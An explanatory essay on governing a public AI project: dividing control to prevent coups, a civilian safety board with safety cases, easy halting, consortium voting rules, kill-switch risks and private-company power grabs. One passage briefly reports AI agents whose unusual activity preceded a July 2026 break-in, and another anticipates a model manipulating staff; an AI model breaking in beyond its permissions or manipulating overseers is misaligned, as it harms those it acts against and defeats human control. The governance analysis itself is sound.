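A development monopoly makes exclusive access much more likely, because it removes every other domestic source of equally strong AI. A legislature or court that wanted to check the monopoly's work would have to ask the monopoly for a model. It could get independent help only if the law gave legislatures and courts their own access, on computers the executive didn't control.

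All of this is prediction, since nobody has used AI to take over a state. It assumes only an ambitious leader and systems that can do the work of people who might have refused, not AI with aims of its own.

States have long guarded against coups by dividing armed force between rival bodies. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control over AI helps only if no single coalition can block every way of regaining control. Suppose there are three ways to shut down a public AI project:

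- The president orders the data centre's operators to switch it off.
- Congress orders the power company to cut the electricity.
- A court sends marshals, and the operators let them in.

Each of the three checks fails if anyone it depends on refuses to cooperate. The operators and the power company could together block all three. If the data centre had its own power station and Congress had to send its order to the operators, the operators alone could block all three. The checks would all depend on the same few people, even though they would appear independent.

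### Safeguards for a public AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse's main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts that Congress would give legal power over the project. The staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough to continue. They would need one before and after the main training run, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model got access to new systems or data. The board could approve each step only by a supermajority, so on a board of nine with a two-thirds rule, four members could block it.

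Stopping work would be much easier than continuing it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer halts would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt. Since the computers would be cut off from outside networks, one designated person on site would carry out these orders. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. One team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unusual activity in May 2026, and rules like these might have stopped the tests before the break-in in July.

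Staff could also appeal against a decision they thought unsafe, using a process modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel from outside their chain of command would hear the case, and staff could stay anonymous by having somebody else present it. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy the system that American intelligence agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year, around 1960, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Existing law might not protect every contractor who spoke up, because contractors must show a "substantial and specific danger", and AI risks are often hard to specify in advance.

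A single project could apply one set of safety limits without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore them. But Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. The project would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and its political leaders would have to tolerate the delay.

These safeguards are better at catching accidents than at restraining a president. Hastings-Woodhouse does plan for an attempted power grab inside the project, but a president who could dismiss board members would not need to persuade them. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency whose appeals process Hastings-Woodhouse wants to copy. Senator Sanders's commission could have the same problem, since the president would nominate its members, though from a bipartisan list.

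Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that the project might tolerate a greater risk of concentrated power than of permanently losing control of an AI. That would be reasonable if voters could later take the power back. But if a leader with advanced AI could keep it indefinitely, both outcomes would be permanent, and the board should treat them as similarly serious.

### One state or a consortium?

Voters in a democracy can dismiss a government that misuses its AI, as long as elections remain fair. People in other countries have no vote in those elections, even though the AI may affect them just as much. A consortium of governments would represent more of these people, but less directly. Voters would elect a government, which would appoint a delegate, who would share responsibility with other countries' delegates and could blame them when something went wrong. International organisations also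 usually have immunity from national courts, so anyone the project harmed might have nobody to sue.

A consortium of countries is better placed than a single government to notice if one member's leader abuses the AI. Foreign delegates don't owe their jobs to the host country's president, and their own governments would have reason to worry if the host started using the AI for itself.

How well the members could act on such a warning depends on the voting rules. Suppose five governments vote on whether to start a training run, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of approving it. The run will be approved 33 per cent of the time if all five must agree (0.8⁵), and 94 per cent of the time if a simple majority is enough. But if all five must also agree to stop a run that has become dangerous, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of wanting to stop it, the run will continue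 67 per cent of the time.

A cautious consortium would therefore require wide agreement to start a run and let one or two members stop it, much as Hastings-Woodhouse's rules make halting easier than continuing. But a member with a secret project could use its veto to hold back the shared one, and any member could threaten to stop the work unless it got something in return.

| | One state | Consortium |
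|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the leaders | The country's voters, if elections remain fair | Member governments, if enough of them agree |
| Who can stop a dangerous run | The government, quickly | One member or all of them, depending on the rules |
| What happens in a dispute | The government decides | Work may stall, or continue when it should stop |
| How someone could abuse the AI | A leader turns it on the country's own institutions | The host seizes it, or members ignore one another's abuses |

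Members' votes would matter only while the country hosting the data centre respected them, because that country could seize it. In Belfield's allied partnership, the United States would probably make the final decisions even without a seizure. If several members could switch off the computers remotely, a seizure would be less useful. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a remote kill switch is itself a security risk, because an attacker could gain control of it and use it.

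### Would private owners be more restrained?

Private companies have most of the same incentives and fewer duties to the public. Their shareholders would keep the whole $100 billion gain in the example above and bear little of the harm. Voters can't dismiss their directors, and freedom-of-information laws don't normally apply to them. The companies can also use politics to resist regulation. According to Munis, Senator Sanders told reporters that AI companies can spend huge sums to defeat candidates who support sensible rules.

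A company could also try to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next AI system before anyone outside knows what it can do. Without proper oversight, they could begin using it to gain power for themselves. This might take only a handful of people, whereas a traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might talk.

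Private ownership keeps the AI separate from the army and police, at least at first, but that separation is weaker than it looks. A government can put heavy pressure on a company without owning it, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the Defense Production Act might let a president take over so much of the country's computing power that private companies could no longer train frontier models, though lawyers dispute this.

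Competition provides a further check. While several companies have models of similar strength, the government, the courts and the public can use one company's AI to examine another's, and no single developer can withhold the best tools from everyone else. So several regulated companies are probably less likely to enable a seizure of power than one government project with weak oversight. That advantage would disappear if one company pulled far ahead of the others.
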